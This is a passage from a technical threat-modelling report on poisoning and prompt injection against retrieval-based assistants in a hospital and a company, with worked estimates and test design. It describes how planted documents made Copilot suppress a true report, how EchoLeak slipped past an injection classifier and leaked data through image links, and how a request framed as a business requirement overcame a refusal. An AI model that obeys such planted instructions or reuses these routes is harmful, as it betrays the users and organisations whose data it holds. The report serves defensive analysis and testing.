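Detection time has the largest effect, followed by clinicians' checking. Most published defences focus on improving retrieval or making the generator less likely to repeat false text, which make less difference here. An edit that lasts one day and that clinicians miss 5% of the time causes about 0.1 harmful uses. If it lasts 180 days and they miss it half the time, it causes about 173.

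The 180-day figure is plausible. Abtahi and colleagues think poisoned healthcare models would commonly go unnoticed for 6–12 months, although this is their expert judgement and concerns training attacks. There is also reason to doubt that clinicians' checks would catch errors. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) classes medication dosing among the higher-risk uses of language models, and concludes from earlier trials that a clinician working with a model can do worse than the model alone. The hospital could measure how often its own clinicians catch errors by showing them test answers, some with wrong doses, in a training session.

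Checking and detection time also affect each other, because a clinician who notices a wrong dose may report it. Let m be the share of errors that clinicians miss and r the share of noticed errors that they report. If the pharmacy withdraws the notice after the first report, and nothing else reveals the edit, the expected number of harmful uses by then is:

`m / ((1 − m) × r)`

With m = 0.2 and r = 0.1, this gives 2.5, and the first report arrives after about six and a half days on average. If clinicians reported half the errors they noticed, the figure would fall to 0.5, so a button beside each answer for reporting a wrong dose could be one of the hospital's cheapest controls. The result doesn't depend on the number of questions a day, because a busier hospital suffers harm faster but also gets its first report sooner. These figures don't apply to the tampered embedding model, because clinicians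 seldom notice a missing recall.

It also exposes a conflict in the original estimate, because an average wait of 180 days for the first report would mean that clinicians report only about one in 280 of the errors they notice. That could be true if they have grown used to the assistant being wrong, but the hospital should decide whether it believes this before it records the figure of 69.

If detection takes 30 days, the estimate ranges from 0.5 harmful uses, with the other four inputs at their low values, to 103, with all four at their high values. Neither extreme is likely, since every guess would have to be wrong in the same direction. Still, "about 12 in 30 days, and possibly anywhere from 1 to 100" is a fairer entry in the threat model than 11.52, which is far more precise than the hospital's guesses justify.

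### Urgent edits and emergency access

The emergency route publishes urgent notices before anyone reviews them. We can use the same invented inputs to estimate the harm from waiting for approval instead. Suppose a genuine warning arrives in the evening and waits 12 hours for a second approver. Two questions on the topic would normally arrive in that time, and if the old dose is as dangerous as the dose in a false warning, the delay causes 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.192 harmful uses. A false warning that goes live at once and stays up for an hour before a reviewer removes it causes 0.016.

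On those figures, publishing urgent notices first and reviewing them afterwards is safer unless false ones outnumber genuine ones by 12 to 1. But if nobody reviews a false notice and it stays up for 30 days, it causes 11.52 harmful uses, and one false notice in every 60 or so would cancel the benefit. The hospital should therefore make urgent notices expire if nobody approves them in time, and alert the on-call pharmacist before they do. The index must also accept urgent notices immediately. If it updates only at night, a notice published at nine in the morning won't reach the assistant until the next day.

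When an unconscious patient arrives, a doctor may need records that her account can't normally open. Many hospitals have a "break-glass" procedure that lets her open them at once and logs that she did. The assistant has to apply the same access, or its answer will leave out the patient's allergies. A thief with her password could also use the procedure to read records, so someone should review each use the next day. Emergency access should expand only what she can read, since a ward doctor doesn't need to edit a pharmacy notice in an emergency.

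### Auditing under privacy rules

Once the pharmacy finds a false dose, it has to identify the patients who may have received it. That means examining clinicians' questions and patients' notes, which privacy law protects. Abtahi and colleagues argue that HIPAA, the main US law on health privacy, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation can delay the discovery of an attack, because hospitals avoid large searches of identifiable records for fear of breaking the rules. They accept that both laws allow security monitoring under certain conditions, and call the difficulties operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers.

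The hospital can avoid much of the conflict by keeping two logs. One records which version of which document went into each answer and contains no patient information. The other holds the full prompts and has tighter access controls. In the 30-day example, clinicians ask 24,000 questions, but only 96 prompts contain the false notice (4 × 0.8 × 30). An investigator can find those 96 in the first log and then ask to open only the matching prompts in the second.

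That works for the edited notice and the vendor feed. The hostile note is harder, because searching other records for similar notes means reading about patients with no known connection to the attack. The hospital should agree on the grounds for such a search with its privacy officer before an investigation begins.

### When the knowledge base is in doubt

If the hospital suspects an attack but hasn't confirmed it, the assistant needs a safe way to carry on or stop. Med-TrustRouter falls back on the model's own answer, which was correct for 86.4% of the exam questions with misleading passages but only 48.1% of the PubMedQA questions. That would be a poor fallback for this hospital, because the model's training data can't include a local shortage that began on Monday. An answer generated without a source might also look just like one with a source.

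A pharmacist is a safer fallback, but one pharmacist can't answer 800 questions a day, or about 33 an hour. The response should therefore match the suspected part of the system:

- If one notice is in doubt, the assistant can withdraw it and send questions about that drug to a pharmacist. In the example, that is 4 questions a day.
- If the vendor feed is in doubt, the hospital can restore the last delivery it trusts and show its date beside each answer. Pharmacists must then check by hand for any recalls issued since.
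- If the embedding model is in doubt, no search is reliable. The hospital should turn the assistant off and direct clinicians to the original documents.
- If a patient's notes are in doubt, the assistant can stop reading that patient's notes and tell the clinician that it has done so.

Someone must have the authority to take these steps at any hour, and ward staff must know where the original documents are. An attacker could also exploit the fallback by raising false alarms until the hospital turns the assistant off, so staff should record who asked for each shutdown and why.

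### What FDA guidance and HIPAA require

The US regulator, the FDA, issued *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* on 3 February 2026. The guidance gives device manufacturers nonbinding recommendations on design, labelling and the documents they submit before selling a device. According to a forum summary, *An Overview of FDA's Guidance on Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, it applies to software and isn't limited to devices that connect to a network.

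Some of the duties behind the guidance are binding. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that the guidance addresses section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which sets requirements for "cyber devices". These are, broadly, devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The security company Blue Goat Cyber says section 524B requires a software bill of materials and a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities once the device is on sale. The guidance also recommends that threat models cover trust boundaries.

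These duties fall on the manufacturer, so a hospital that only buys a device doesn't have to meet them. It can still ask the seller for the documents. Whether the assistant is a device depends on what it does. US law excludes some software that advises clinicians, provided they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. A hospital that builds its own assistant should get legal advice before relying on this exclusion.

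HIPAA's integrity standard, in the Security Rule at 45 CFR 164.312(c), applies directly to the hospital. It requires policies and procedures that protect electronic health information about identifiable patients from improper alteration or destruction. It applies to health insurers, healthcare clearinghouses and providers that send standard transactions such as insurance claims electronically. It also applies to their "business associates", companies that handle such information for them. These would normally include the scribe company and the hosting company, which receives patients' notes in the prompts.

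The rule also lists a mechanism for confirming that nobody has improperly altered the information. This item is "addressable", which means an organisation may use a reasonable alternative if it records why. The US health department proposed removing most of that flexibility in January 2025, so the hospital should check the current text. The same section also requires audit controls and a procedure for obtaining patient information in an emergency.

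The integrity standard protects patient information, which the hospital's drug monographs, protocols and pharmacy notices don't contain. It therefore clearly covers only one of the four scenarios, the hostile note, and only if someone improperly alters the record. A patient who lies to the scribe has arguably altered nothing, because the note accurately records what the patient said. The false dose limit could reach far more patients, but a hospital could comply fully with the standard without anyone checking its pharmacy notices.

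## A worked threat model for a company document assistant

At the hospital, 46 staff could edit the assistant's documents. In many companies nearly everyone can, because the assistant searches the shared folders where people save their work. An insider at such a company needs no special role to edit those documents, and nobody can review every file before the assistant reads it.

The firm used here is invented, as are its staff and all its numbers. It has 4,000 employees. Its shared store holds 60,000 files, and 3,500 employees can write to it. A separate policy collection holds 800 files on matters such as payments, leave and contracts, and only 12 people can write to that. Suppose that each writer's account has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of falling into hostile hands or belonging to someone who turns hostile. If these cases are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is:

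`shared store: 1 − 0.999^3500 = 97%`

`policy collection: 1 − 0.999^12 = 1.2%`

The firm should therefore plan on the assumption that somebody hostile can write to the shared store.

### What one employee's file can do

In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested this on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's files and email. Their attacker is an employee who can save a file and share it with colleagues, but can't change anyone else's documents or tamper with the software. In their example, a saleswoman writes a false report of falling sales to contradict her manager's accurate report.

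The false report alone was not enough, because Copilot described and linked to both reports, which would probably have made a reader suspicious. The attack worked once the saleswoman added a sentence claiming that her report took precedence over all others. Copilot then reported falling sales and never mentioned the manager's report. Another added sentence made Copilot leave out the link to her file as well. A third sentence, which marked the file as confidential, made Copilot refuse to discuss the sales, even though the true report remained available.

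The false file began to affect answers after one to seven minutes, depending on how many related documents the store held. When the attacker could read only half of the related documents, the attack took longer but still worked. RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured these delays rather than a success rate, so the firm can't tell from their work how often such a file would fail. They report no fix from Microsoft.

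They suggest scanning retrieved text for hostile instructions, but they accept that an assistant can't ignore every instruction it retrieves, because an employee may want it to follow a written guide. Company policies are especially awkward to scan because they are mostly instructions to staff.

### Choosing what to index

The firm could index everything, index only the policy collection, or search the policy collection first. Suppose employees ask 2,000 questions a day. The policy collection answers 600 of them, the shared store answers 1,200, and neither answers the other 200.

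One way to search the policy collection first is to add a bonus to the scores of policy files, but a planted file might still reach the prompt and instruct the generator to ignore the policy files. A stricter way is to search the shared store only if the policy search finds nothing relevant. The table uses the stricter version and assumes that the policy search wrongly finds nothing for 5% of policy questions, and that it treats an irrelevant policy as relevant for 10% of the questions that only the shared store can answer.

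| Design | Questions with an answer in the files searched | Questions that search the shared store | Policy questions among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index everything | 1,800 | 2,000 | 600 |
| Index only the policy collection | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Search the policy collection first | 1,650 | 1,310 | 30 |

The strict version keeps 92% of the coverage and cuts exposed policy questions by 95%. But about two-thirds of all questions still draw on files that 3,500 people can write, so a false project report or customer note remains as dangerous as before. For payments, where errors are expensive, the assistant should report that it found no policy instead of falling back on the shared store.

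The policy collection also takes time to maintain. If each file needs half an hour of review a year, the whole collection needs 400 hours, or about 33 for each of the 12 writers. If they fall behind, the assistant will present outdated rules as current.

### EchoLeak and the open mailbox

None of these designs helps if the assistant also reads email, because then anyone can write something it may retrieve. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is an account from the team that found it at the security company Aim. An attacker with no account at the victim's company needed only an employee's email address. The attack worked when the employee asked Copilot a question for which it retrieved the attacker's email, even if she never clicked on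 anything.

The attack crossed two trust boundaries. First, text from outside the company entered the prompt and Copilot followed it, which is indirect prompt injection. Company data then left through an image in Copilot's answer. Copilot put sensitive details in the image's web address, and the employee's browser sent them to the attacker when it automatically requested the image.

Microsoft had defences at both boundaries. A classifier checked incoming text for injections, but it passed the email's instructions, which read like a request to the employee. A filter removed outside links from answers but missed one way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. The researchers also included sections on several everyday office topics in the email so that Copilot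 would retrieve it for many questions.

According to Reddy and Gujral (2025) in *EchoLeak*, the flaw was reported to Microsoft in January 2025, fixed in May and publicly disclosed on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers.

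Ravia says that, as far as the team knows, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. Aim sold protection against such attacks, so it had an interest in making that claim. But Microsoft's entry, as reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, marks the flaw as exclusive to a hosted service, so customers had no software of their own to patch. Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft has reportedly since added options to exclude outside messages from some of Copilot's work.

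### The same weakness in 2026

Similar attacks came before and after EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot leak from February 2024 that also began with an email but needed the victim to click a link in the answer. In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, which could expose data including email messages, meeting details and login codes (Taler, *SearchLeak*, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the EchoLeak team, now at Cato Networks, published three more attacks on 3 December under the name ReLeak.

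| Leak | What the attacker sent | What the victim had to do | Fixed by Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, 2024 | An email | Click a link in Copilot's answer | July 2024 |
| EchoLeak | An email | Use Copilot as usual | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | A link to a genuine Microsoft address | Click it | 2026 |
| ReLeak | An email | Use Copilot as usual | September to November 2026 |

SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* explains that the link itself contained the instructions for Copilot's search. The attack needed no hostile document, so controls on the knowledge base wouldn't have stopped it.

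The ReLeak attacks used new routes to get data out. In one attack, Copilot saved a file containing a link, and a Microsoft background service later opened the link. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, this could happen after the conversation had ended. Another attack used Copilot's code-running tool, which Microsoft's documentation described as cut off from the network. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed one presented as a routine business requirement. Cato knew of no affected customers.

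Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three stops the theft. The firm can't remove the private data without making the assistant useless. It can keep outside email away from any conversation that uses confidential files, but employees then couldn't ask the assistant to compare a supplier's message with the contract. Blocking every way to send data out is harder. Microsoft closed several after EchoLeak, and the researchers found others.

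### Permissions that go stale

The assistant must also answer each employee using only files that employee is allowed to read. One common method copies each file's permissions into the index and filters on the copy when someone asks a question. Access then depends on permission data that the index took in earlier, as Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search* explains, and that data can be wrong even when the file's own permissions are correct.

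Microsoft's documentation describes a 2026 preview of its search service that can index files and their permissions from the document store SharePoint. If someone changes the permissions on a single file that has its own settings, the next successful indexing run picks up the change. If someone changes the permissions on a folder or site, the files inside inherit the change in SharePoint, but the index keeps the old permissions until an administrator orders a resynchronisation. The documentation also warns that sensitivity labels reach the index only at the next successful run.

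Suppose the firm's indexer runs at 2 a.m. every day and a manager withdraws access to a file at 9 a.m. The assistant will apply the old permission for another 17 hours, or 41 if the next run fails. If the manager withdraws access to a folder instead, the assistant could keep applying the old permission indefinitely.

Group membership can go stale too. AWS's *Document-level access controls* describes a service that determines a user's groups from data it copied earlier, so someone who has left a group would presumably keep that group's access until the next copy. Microsoft's preview looks up SharePoint groups when the user asks a question. For firms that need the full set of SharePoint permissions, Microsoft recommends sending the question to SharePoint, which applies the current rules.

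Deleted text can also survive in a cache. RoyChowdhury and colleagues found that Copilot kept using a deleted false report for about 42 seconds, and text removed from a genuine file for about three minutes. The link in the answer then no longer worked, so a reader couldn't check the source or easily find out who wrote it. A confidential file that someone shares by mistake and quickly withdraws may leak in the same way, even if nobody opened it. These were Copilot's delays in 2024, and an index that updates once a night could keep deleted text much longer.

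When the firm deletes a file, it should also delete the file's chunks, their embeddings and any cached answers. Researchers have reconstructed text from embeddings, so a leftover embedding could expose the deleted content.

### Isolation without confidentiality

Geometric access control builds the permissions into the embeddings instead of storing them beside the text. Each access policy p has a secret transformation f_p, and the database stores the transformed embedding:

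`v = f_p(e)`

The system transforms an employee's question in the same way, so the question is placed near documents under the same policy and far from the rest. This is meant to let an outside company run the database without seeing the original embeddings.

One version appends an "anchor", a block of numbers that all documents under one policy share and that is at right angles to every other policy's anchor. Let M be the anchor's size, and let s be the ordinary similarity between question and document, which lies between −1 and 1. For a document under another policy, a separate rotation may change this to s′, which has the same range. After rescaling, the similarities are:

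`same policy: (s + M²) / (1 + M²)`

`different policy: s′ / (1 + M²)`

A permitted document scores at least (M² − 1) / (1 + M²), and a forbidden one scores at most 1 / (1 + M²). So if M² is greater than 2, every permitted document outranks every forbidden one, whatever the question.

In *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026) tested three published methods and a combination of two of them. To test isolation, they used 3,600 medical documents under nine policies.

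| Property | What it means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A search returns nothing from another policy | Held: no forbidden passages, against about 86% with no access control |
| Confidentiality | Nobody can work back to the original embeddings | Failed after 200–400 matched pairs |
| Resistance to forgery | Nobody can construct a working query for a policy they don't belong to | Failed after 200–1,800 matched pairs |
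| Hidden membership | The database company can't tell which documents share a policy | Failed with no pairs at all |

A matched pair is an original embedding together with its transformed version. The study assumes that the attacker is an employee who colludes with the database company to collect pairs for someone else's policy, which is a demanding assumption. The attacker must also be able to send a forged query directly to the database. Nouyep and colleagues counted an attack as successful when its top ten results agreed at least 80% with the correct ones. They tested research prototypes, none known to be in commercial use.

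The attack in the last row needs no such help. The database company could sort the stored embeddings into their policy groups almost perfectly, so it might notice that a small new group had appeared just before a merger. In the study, a perfect filter that removed forbidden documents before the search led to just as many relevant results as the geometry did, so the firm gains little from the geometry if it trusts its database company. The method also doesn't protect against an administrator who assigns a file to the wrong policy.

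### Three scenarios and an assistant that acts

In the invented scenarios below, the firm searches its policy collection first. The last column gives the risk that remains with the control in place.

| Scenario | Owner | Control | Warning sign | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee plants a false payment policy | Finance director | Payment questions search only the policy collection, where two people approve each change | A new shared file matches payment questions closely | Low for payments; moderate for subjects without a policy file |
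| A departing administrator relabels confidential files | Head of information security | A second person approves changes to whole folders; an urgent resynchronisation follows any correction | An ordinary test account finds a confidential file | Moderate: nobody can recall what staff have already read |
| A thief steals the indexing connector's credentials | Head of IT | Access only to the sites it indexes; no stored password | The connector signs in from a new place, or edits files | Moderate: the thief can still read those sites |
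| A false document leads the assistant to make a payment | Finance director | The payment system requires a phone call before it accepts new bank details | A supplier's details change shortly before a large payment | Low, if the caller uses a number already on file |

**The false payment policy.** An employee saves a "revised" payment policy in the shared store. It lets staff accept a supplier's new bank details by email, without phoning the supplier. If the assistant searched everything, her file could compete with the true policy for a place in the search results and, with one added sentence, might displace it. The finance team can look for such files by running common payment questions against the shared store without passing the results to the generator. The assistant may still fail to recognise an oddly worded payment question and search the shared store anyway.

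Deleting the file may not end the problem. RoyChowdhury and colleagues point out that someone may have copied the false answer into a new document, which the assistant can then retrieve. The firm needs to keep the text of each retrieved passage in its logs so that it can search for copies after deleting the original.

**The departing administrator.** On her last Friday, an administrator opens a folder of 400 confidential files to all staff and orders a resynchronisation. An employee who asks about next year's budget may receive passages from a redundancy plan without having looked for it. On Monday, a colleague notices and restricts access to the folder again. SharePoint blocks the files at once, but the assistant goes on using them because a change to a folder doesn't reach the index by itself. Anyone who checked the folder would think the leak was over, so the security team should test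 the fix by asking the assistant a question from an ordinary account. Removing the administrator's rights on the day she gave notice would have prevented this, but the firm may need her to work until she leaves.

**The stolen credentials.** The connector copies files and their permissions into the index. Microsoft's setup instructions call for either "full control" over all SharePoint sites or a narrower permission limited to selected sites. A thief who stole the credentials of a connector with full control could read, and perhaps change, all 60,800 files, although the connector normally only copies them. Microsoft also supports a credential that relies on the connector's verified identity instead of a stored secret, so there is no password in a settings file to steal.

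Cancelling the credentials stops new access but doesn't remove anything the thief planted. In August 2026, Varonis described CoSnitch, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot that hid instructions in the assistant's memory of a user. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports the researchers' warning that the hidden instructions survived password changes. The firm would have to compare its files with copies from before the theft, rebuild the index and clear any stored memory.

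Its logs may also be incomplete. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's research agent that sent stolen data out from OpenAI's servers. The victim's computers and network might have recorded nothing, so the firm should ask its suppliers for records of outgoing requests before it signs a contract.

Suppose the firm lets the assistant change suppliers' bank details, and a criminal asks it to redirect a £50,000 payment. With the same invented probabilities as before, the retriever returns the false policy 80% of the time, and the generator follows it in 60% of those cases.

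| Who completes the change | Chance that the fraud succeeds | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant alone | 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% | £24,000 |
| A clerk who misses 20% of false requests | 0.48 × 0.2 = 9.6% | £4,800 |
| The payment system, after a phone call that misses 5% | 0.48 × 0.05 = 2.4% | £1,200 |

The clerk's check works only if she sees something other than the assistant's summary. If she relies on the assistant's statement that the request complies with policy, she is checking the false document against itself, and the chance returns towards 48%. She should see the original request, the approved policy and the supplier's old details. The phone call is a stronger check because the payment system enforces it, and no document the assistant reads can change that rule.

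## Testing whether the defences hold

The estimates for the hospital and the company depend on invented probabilities, such as a 60% chance that the generator follows a false document. Tests can replace some of those guesses with measurements. They can also show whether a control works on the organisation's own system, which a success rate published for another system can't show.

### Turning a threat into a test

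A test needs the adversary's access and goal from the threat model, plus a way of deciding the result. The team should write all of this down before it starts. For the pharmacist who edits a dose limit, the hospital's entries might look like this (the details are invented):

| Entry | Test of an edited dose limit |
|---|---|
| Starting access | An ordinary pharmacist's account, in a copy of the system |
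| Permitted changes | Edits to existing notices; no new documents and no changes to labels or models |
| Goal | The assistant gives the false limit |
| Success measure | Share of edited notices for which at least one of five differently worded questions gets the false limit as its answer |
| Baseline | The same questions with the notices unedited, and with the control switched off |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 80 notices, whatever the results so far |

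Without a stopping rule, a team may stop testing when the results look good, which makes the defence seem stronger than it is. Even with a rule, the team should stop immediately if a test edit reaches the live assistant.

The baseline takes the most work. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, collect four answers to each question: with clean and with poisoned documents, and with the defence off and on. They ran TrustRAG, the filter for conflicting passages, on 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each. Without the filter, 60 answers contained the attacker's answer. The filter removed it from 20 of those, but it then appeared in 20 others. If P is the share of questions on which the defence prevents the attacker's answer, and J the share on which it introduces it, the net reduction is:

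`N = P − J = 0.20 − 0.20 = 0`

If we count only the attacks it prevented, the filter stopped a third of attacks. It had another side effect on the clean documents, where nobody had planted anything: switching it on raised the number of responses containing the attacker's answer by 12.

### Tests for outsiders, insiders and suppliers

A test of outsider attacks starts from a route open to the public. At the hospital, the tester would speak to the AI scribe as a patient and check what reaches the notes. If an engineer places the text directly in the store instead, the test doesn't measure how likely an outsider is to get it there.

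In an insider test, the tester needs a real editor's permissions, because an administrator's account would allow too much and an ordinary user's too little. The tester should also know what a pharmacist knows, including which checks run on each edit. The attacks must include in-place edits, deletions and relabelling. Arzanipour and colleagues define poisoning as only adding documents, so a test plan based on their definition would omit all three. Deletions also need their own measure of success, such as whether a recall warning that used to appear is now missing.

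Tests of permission labels need to cover missing labels as well as altered ones. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed 12.5% of the labels in a test system. When the system treated unlabelled documents as open, four models copied passages from forbidden documents in 9.4–12.5% of cases. When it treated them as closed, the copying stopped, but ordinary answers became slightly worse.

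In a supply-chain test, engineers swap a tampered component into an isolated copy of the system. The hospital's engineers could alter an embedding model so that it misses notices about one fictional drug, then give it to the colleagues who normally approve new models. They should mix in some sound models, because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The engineers can't alter the hosted generator's weights, but they can put a small program in front of it that changes the answers to chosen questions. The copy should hold no patient data or working passwords and have no outside connection. The hospital should also block the tampered model's hash in the live system, in case somebody installs the model there by mistake.

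### Matching the measure to the claim

Liu and colleagues also surveyed 118 papers that test RAG defences and sorted them by what they measured. Only 21 (17.8%) mainly measured whether protected content reached a user or whether an attacker could reconstruct it. Of the 15 papers concerned with copyright or ownership, 11 mainly measured whether an owner could detect afterwards that a system had used the documents, which may help the owner in a dispute but doesn't keep the text private. None of the 15 mainly measured copying in the answers.

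Their own experiment shows how much two measures can differ. A guard checked each answer and removed any run of eight tokens that matched a protected document. An automated attacker asked three questions, choosing each one after seeing the previous reply. People had also written three questions about facts in each document, and the attacker never saw these questions. The results below are for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

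| Measure | No guard (%) | Guard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents from which the attacker obtained a copied 20-token passage | 72.5 | 0.0 |
| Hidden facts recovered | 60.0 | 48.3 |
| Documents identified as the source from the replies | 25.0 | 42.5 |

There is good evidence that the guard prevents long copying, but it does not keep the documents confidential, since the attacker still recovered nearly half the facts. The 95% interval for that figure runs from 36.7% to 60.8%, so it is uncertain whether the guard reduced fact recovery at all. The measure probably also undercounts recovery, because it counts exact answers. In a separate check, it detected only about half of the responses in which human judges saw some recovery.

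Tests of poisoning can also miscount successful attacks. Dahal and Xiong counted an attack as successful whenever the attacker's answer appeared in the response, as many studies do. They then read the 40 responses whose outcome changed when they switched TrustRAG on. TrustRAG had actually prevented 16 of the 20 attacks it appeared to prevent, but only 6 of the 20 apparent new failures were real. In the other 14, the model mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it.

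When a judge model counted only endorsements as successes, it recorded 35 successful attacks without TrustRAG and 11 with it. The simple count was 60 in both cases. On Natural Questions, the choice of measure changed which defence did better. TrustRAG allowed slightly more successful attacks than a keyword-voting defence adapted from RobustRAG on the simple count (46 against 42), but far fewer when only endorsements counted (7 against 20).

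By the judge's count, a prompt warning Llama-3-8B about unreliable evidence also raised endorsement on HotpotQA from 35 to 61. But similar warnings helped GPT-5.2 considerably against DenialRAG, so a team should test such a prompt with its own generator. The team should also report undecided cases separately. On HotpotQA, the judge couldn't classify 9 answers without TrustRAG and 10 with it, and counting those as safe would make both systems look better than they are.

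### Attackers who respond to the defence

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the attacker had recovered 3.3% of the facts after one question, 5.0% after two and 48.3% after three. A test limited to one question would have made the guard look almost perfect. Of the 118 papers, 51 allowed the attacker a single question, and only 11 let the attacker ask several and adapt them to the replies. The guard's 0.0% for copying also depended on the attack. When another attacker requested text in pieces over four turns, the reassembled passages got past the guard in 1 of 39 cases on Qwen3-8B and 4 of 52 on Phi-4. These counts include only documents the attacker could copy without the guard.

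Adding more planted text can defeat a detector. Dahal and Xiong tested one that looks for unusual retrieval scores and makes the system refuse to answer when it finds them. With one planted passage per question, it caught 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's claim. With five, it caught none, presumably because nothing stands out when most of the passages are false. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) combines three checks and reports a fall in attack success from 79% to 1% over 100 questions, but the attacker in that test didn't adapt to the defence. Two of the three checks can recover the right answer only while planted passages are a minority of those retrieved.

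In a fair adaptive test, the tester receives a description of the defence, has a fixed number of attempts, and learns which ones failed. The tester should develop the attack on one set of notices and run the final version on another. Otherwise the result may reflect tricks that work only on the first set. The team should report the success rate after each attempt, because a single total would hide a jump like the one Liu and colleagues found on the third question.

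### Tests that begin after retrieval

A tester can give the poisoned passage directly to the generator, or put it in the store and run the whole system. The first test measures only the last factor in the three-factor chain, the chance that the answer follows a passage once the system has retrieved it.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose the first kind in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They asked five open models 346 harmful questions and supplied the documents themselves, because a poor retriever might miss a dangerous document and make the model look safer than it is. The table shows how often two of the models answered the harmful questions correctly.

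| Documents supplied | Phi-4-14B (%) | Qwen-2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | 15.9 |
| One contains the answer | 41.0 | 82.9 |
| Related to the subject, without the answer | 12.7 | 17.3 |
| Unrelated | 3.2 | 2.3 |

The differences come from the documents, since nothing else changed. But the 82.9% doesn't measure how often a deployed assistant would give dangerous answers, which also depends on what its store contains and what its retriever finds. Indira Saravanan and Fraser say an end-to-end evaluation would also have to cover the retriever, the rewording of questions and any filters. They ran the benchmark once, and their three automated safety judges often disagreed about which answers were harmful.

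The fact-recovery figures from Liu and colleagues have a similar limit, since they cover only the 40 documents that the retriever found. The share of facts recovered would probably be lower across all the documents.

A whole-pipeline test can give both figures if the team records what the retriever returned. Suppose the hospital edits 80 notices, the retriever returns 64 of them, and the assistant repeats the false limit from 38. The attack then succeeds for 59% of the retrieved notices (38 / 64) and 47.5% of all the edited notices (38 / 80). The first figure helps engineers choose a generator, and the second belongs in the threat model's estimate for an insider.

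A safety filter that passed its tests on questions alone needs testing again with retrieved documents attached, because even harmless documents can change its judgments. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) cites a finding that adding such documents reversed the judgments of one filter, Llama Guard, in roughly 8–11% of cases. A team also cannot assume that processing will neutralise a planted text. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) describes an attack called Confundo, which trains a model to write texts that still work after a system has preprocessed, reranked and paraphrased them.

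### How much zero successes can prove

If no attack succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate how far above. Let n be the number of independent attempts and p the share that succeeded, with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. The upper limit is:

`[p + z²/(2n) + z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)`

When p is zero, this reduces to:

`z² / (n + z²)`

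Since z² is about 3.84, the limits are easy to work out.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 28% |
| 80 | 4.6% |
| 200 | 1.9% |
| 381 | 1.0% |

Patil reports the 1.9% limit for the first version of RAGShield, which stopped every standard insider attack across 200 questions. But those questions drew on only 10 standard insider documents. A check that blocks a false document blocks it for every question the document could have affected, so asking more questions adds little evidence about whether the check would block a different document. A claim about insider documents therefore rests on 10 attempts, which gives a limit of 28%. Another 20 documents came from an adaptive attacker with valid signatures. Counting those as insider documents too lowers the limit to 11%.

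In Patil's test without a defence, the standard insider attack succeeded on only 16 of the 200 questions (8%). The other 184 would probably have counted as failed attacks whatever the defence did.

The unit of analysis is whatever the attacker, or chance, can vary independently. The hospital's test has 80 edited notices and five questions about each, which makes 400 questions. If m is the number of questions per notice and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, the effective number of attempts is roughly:

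`400 / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)`

With m = 5, this gives 400 if ρ is 0, about 133 if it is 0.5, and 80 if it is 1. When every attack fails, ρ can't be estimated from the results, so the cautious choice is 80, with a limit of 4.6%. That limit still assumes the notices are independent. If one tester uses the same trick on all 80, they are closer to a single attempt repeated.

Dahal and Xiong allow for such dependence with a form of bootstrapping that resamples whole groups of questions that share planted passages. But bootstrapping fails when every result is zero, because any resample of zeros is also zero. Liu and colleagues therefore give the guard's 0.0% copying rate an interval of 0.0% to 0.0%. The Wilson upper limit for 40 documents is 8.8%, though a low rate is more believable than the sample alone suggests because the guard removes matching text by rule. Liu and colleagues do report intervals,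 and they had high concern about the uncertainty analysis in 72 of the 118 papers, which gave single figures without intervals.

### False alarms on legitimate edits

Any detector can catch more attacks by flagging more documents, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. In *GATE AI*, a vendor's evaluation of its own prompt-injection detector, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) used one threshold across all 16 public benchmarks, set to keep false alarms to 1% or less overall. They chose 1% as roughly the rate above which users start to ignore alerts. To compare the detector with a competitor, they adjusted the threshold to match the competitor's false-alarm rate where one was available.

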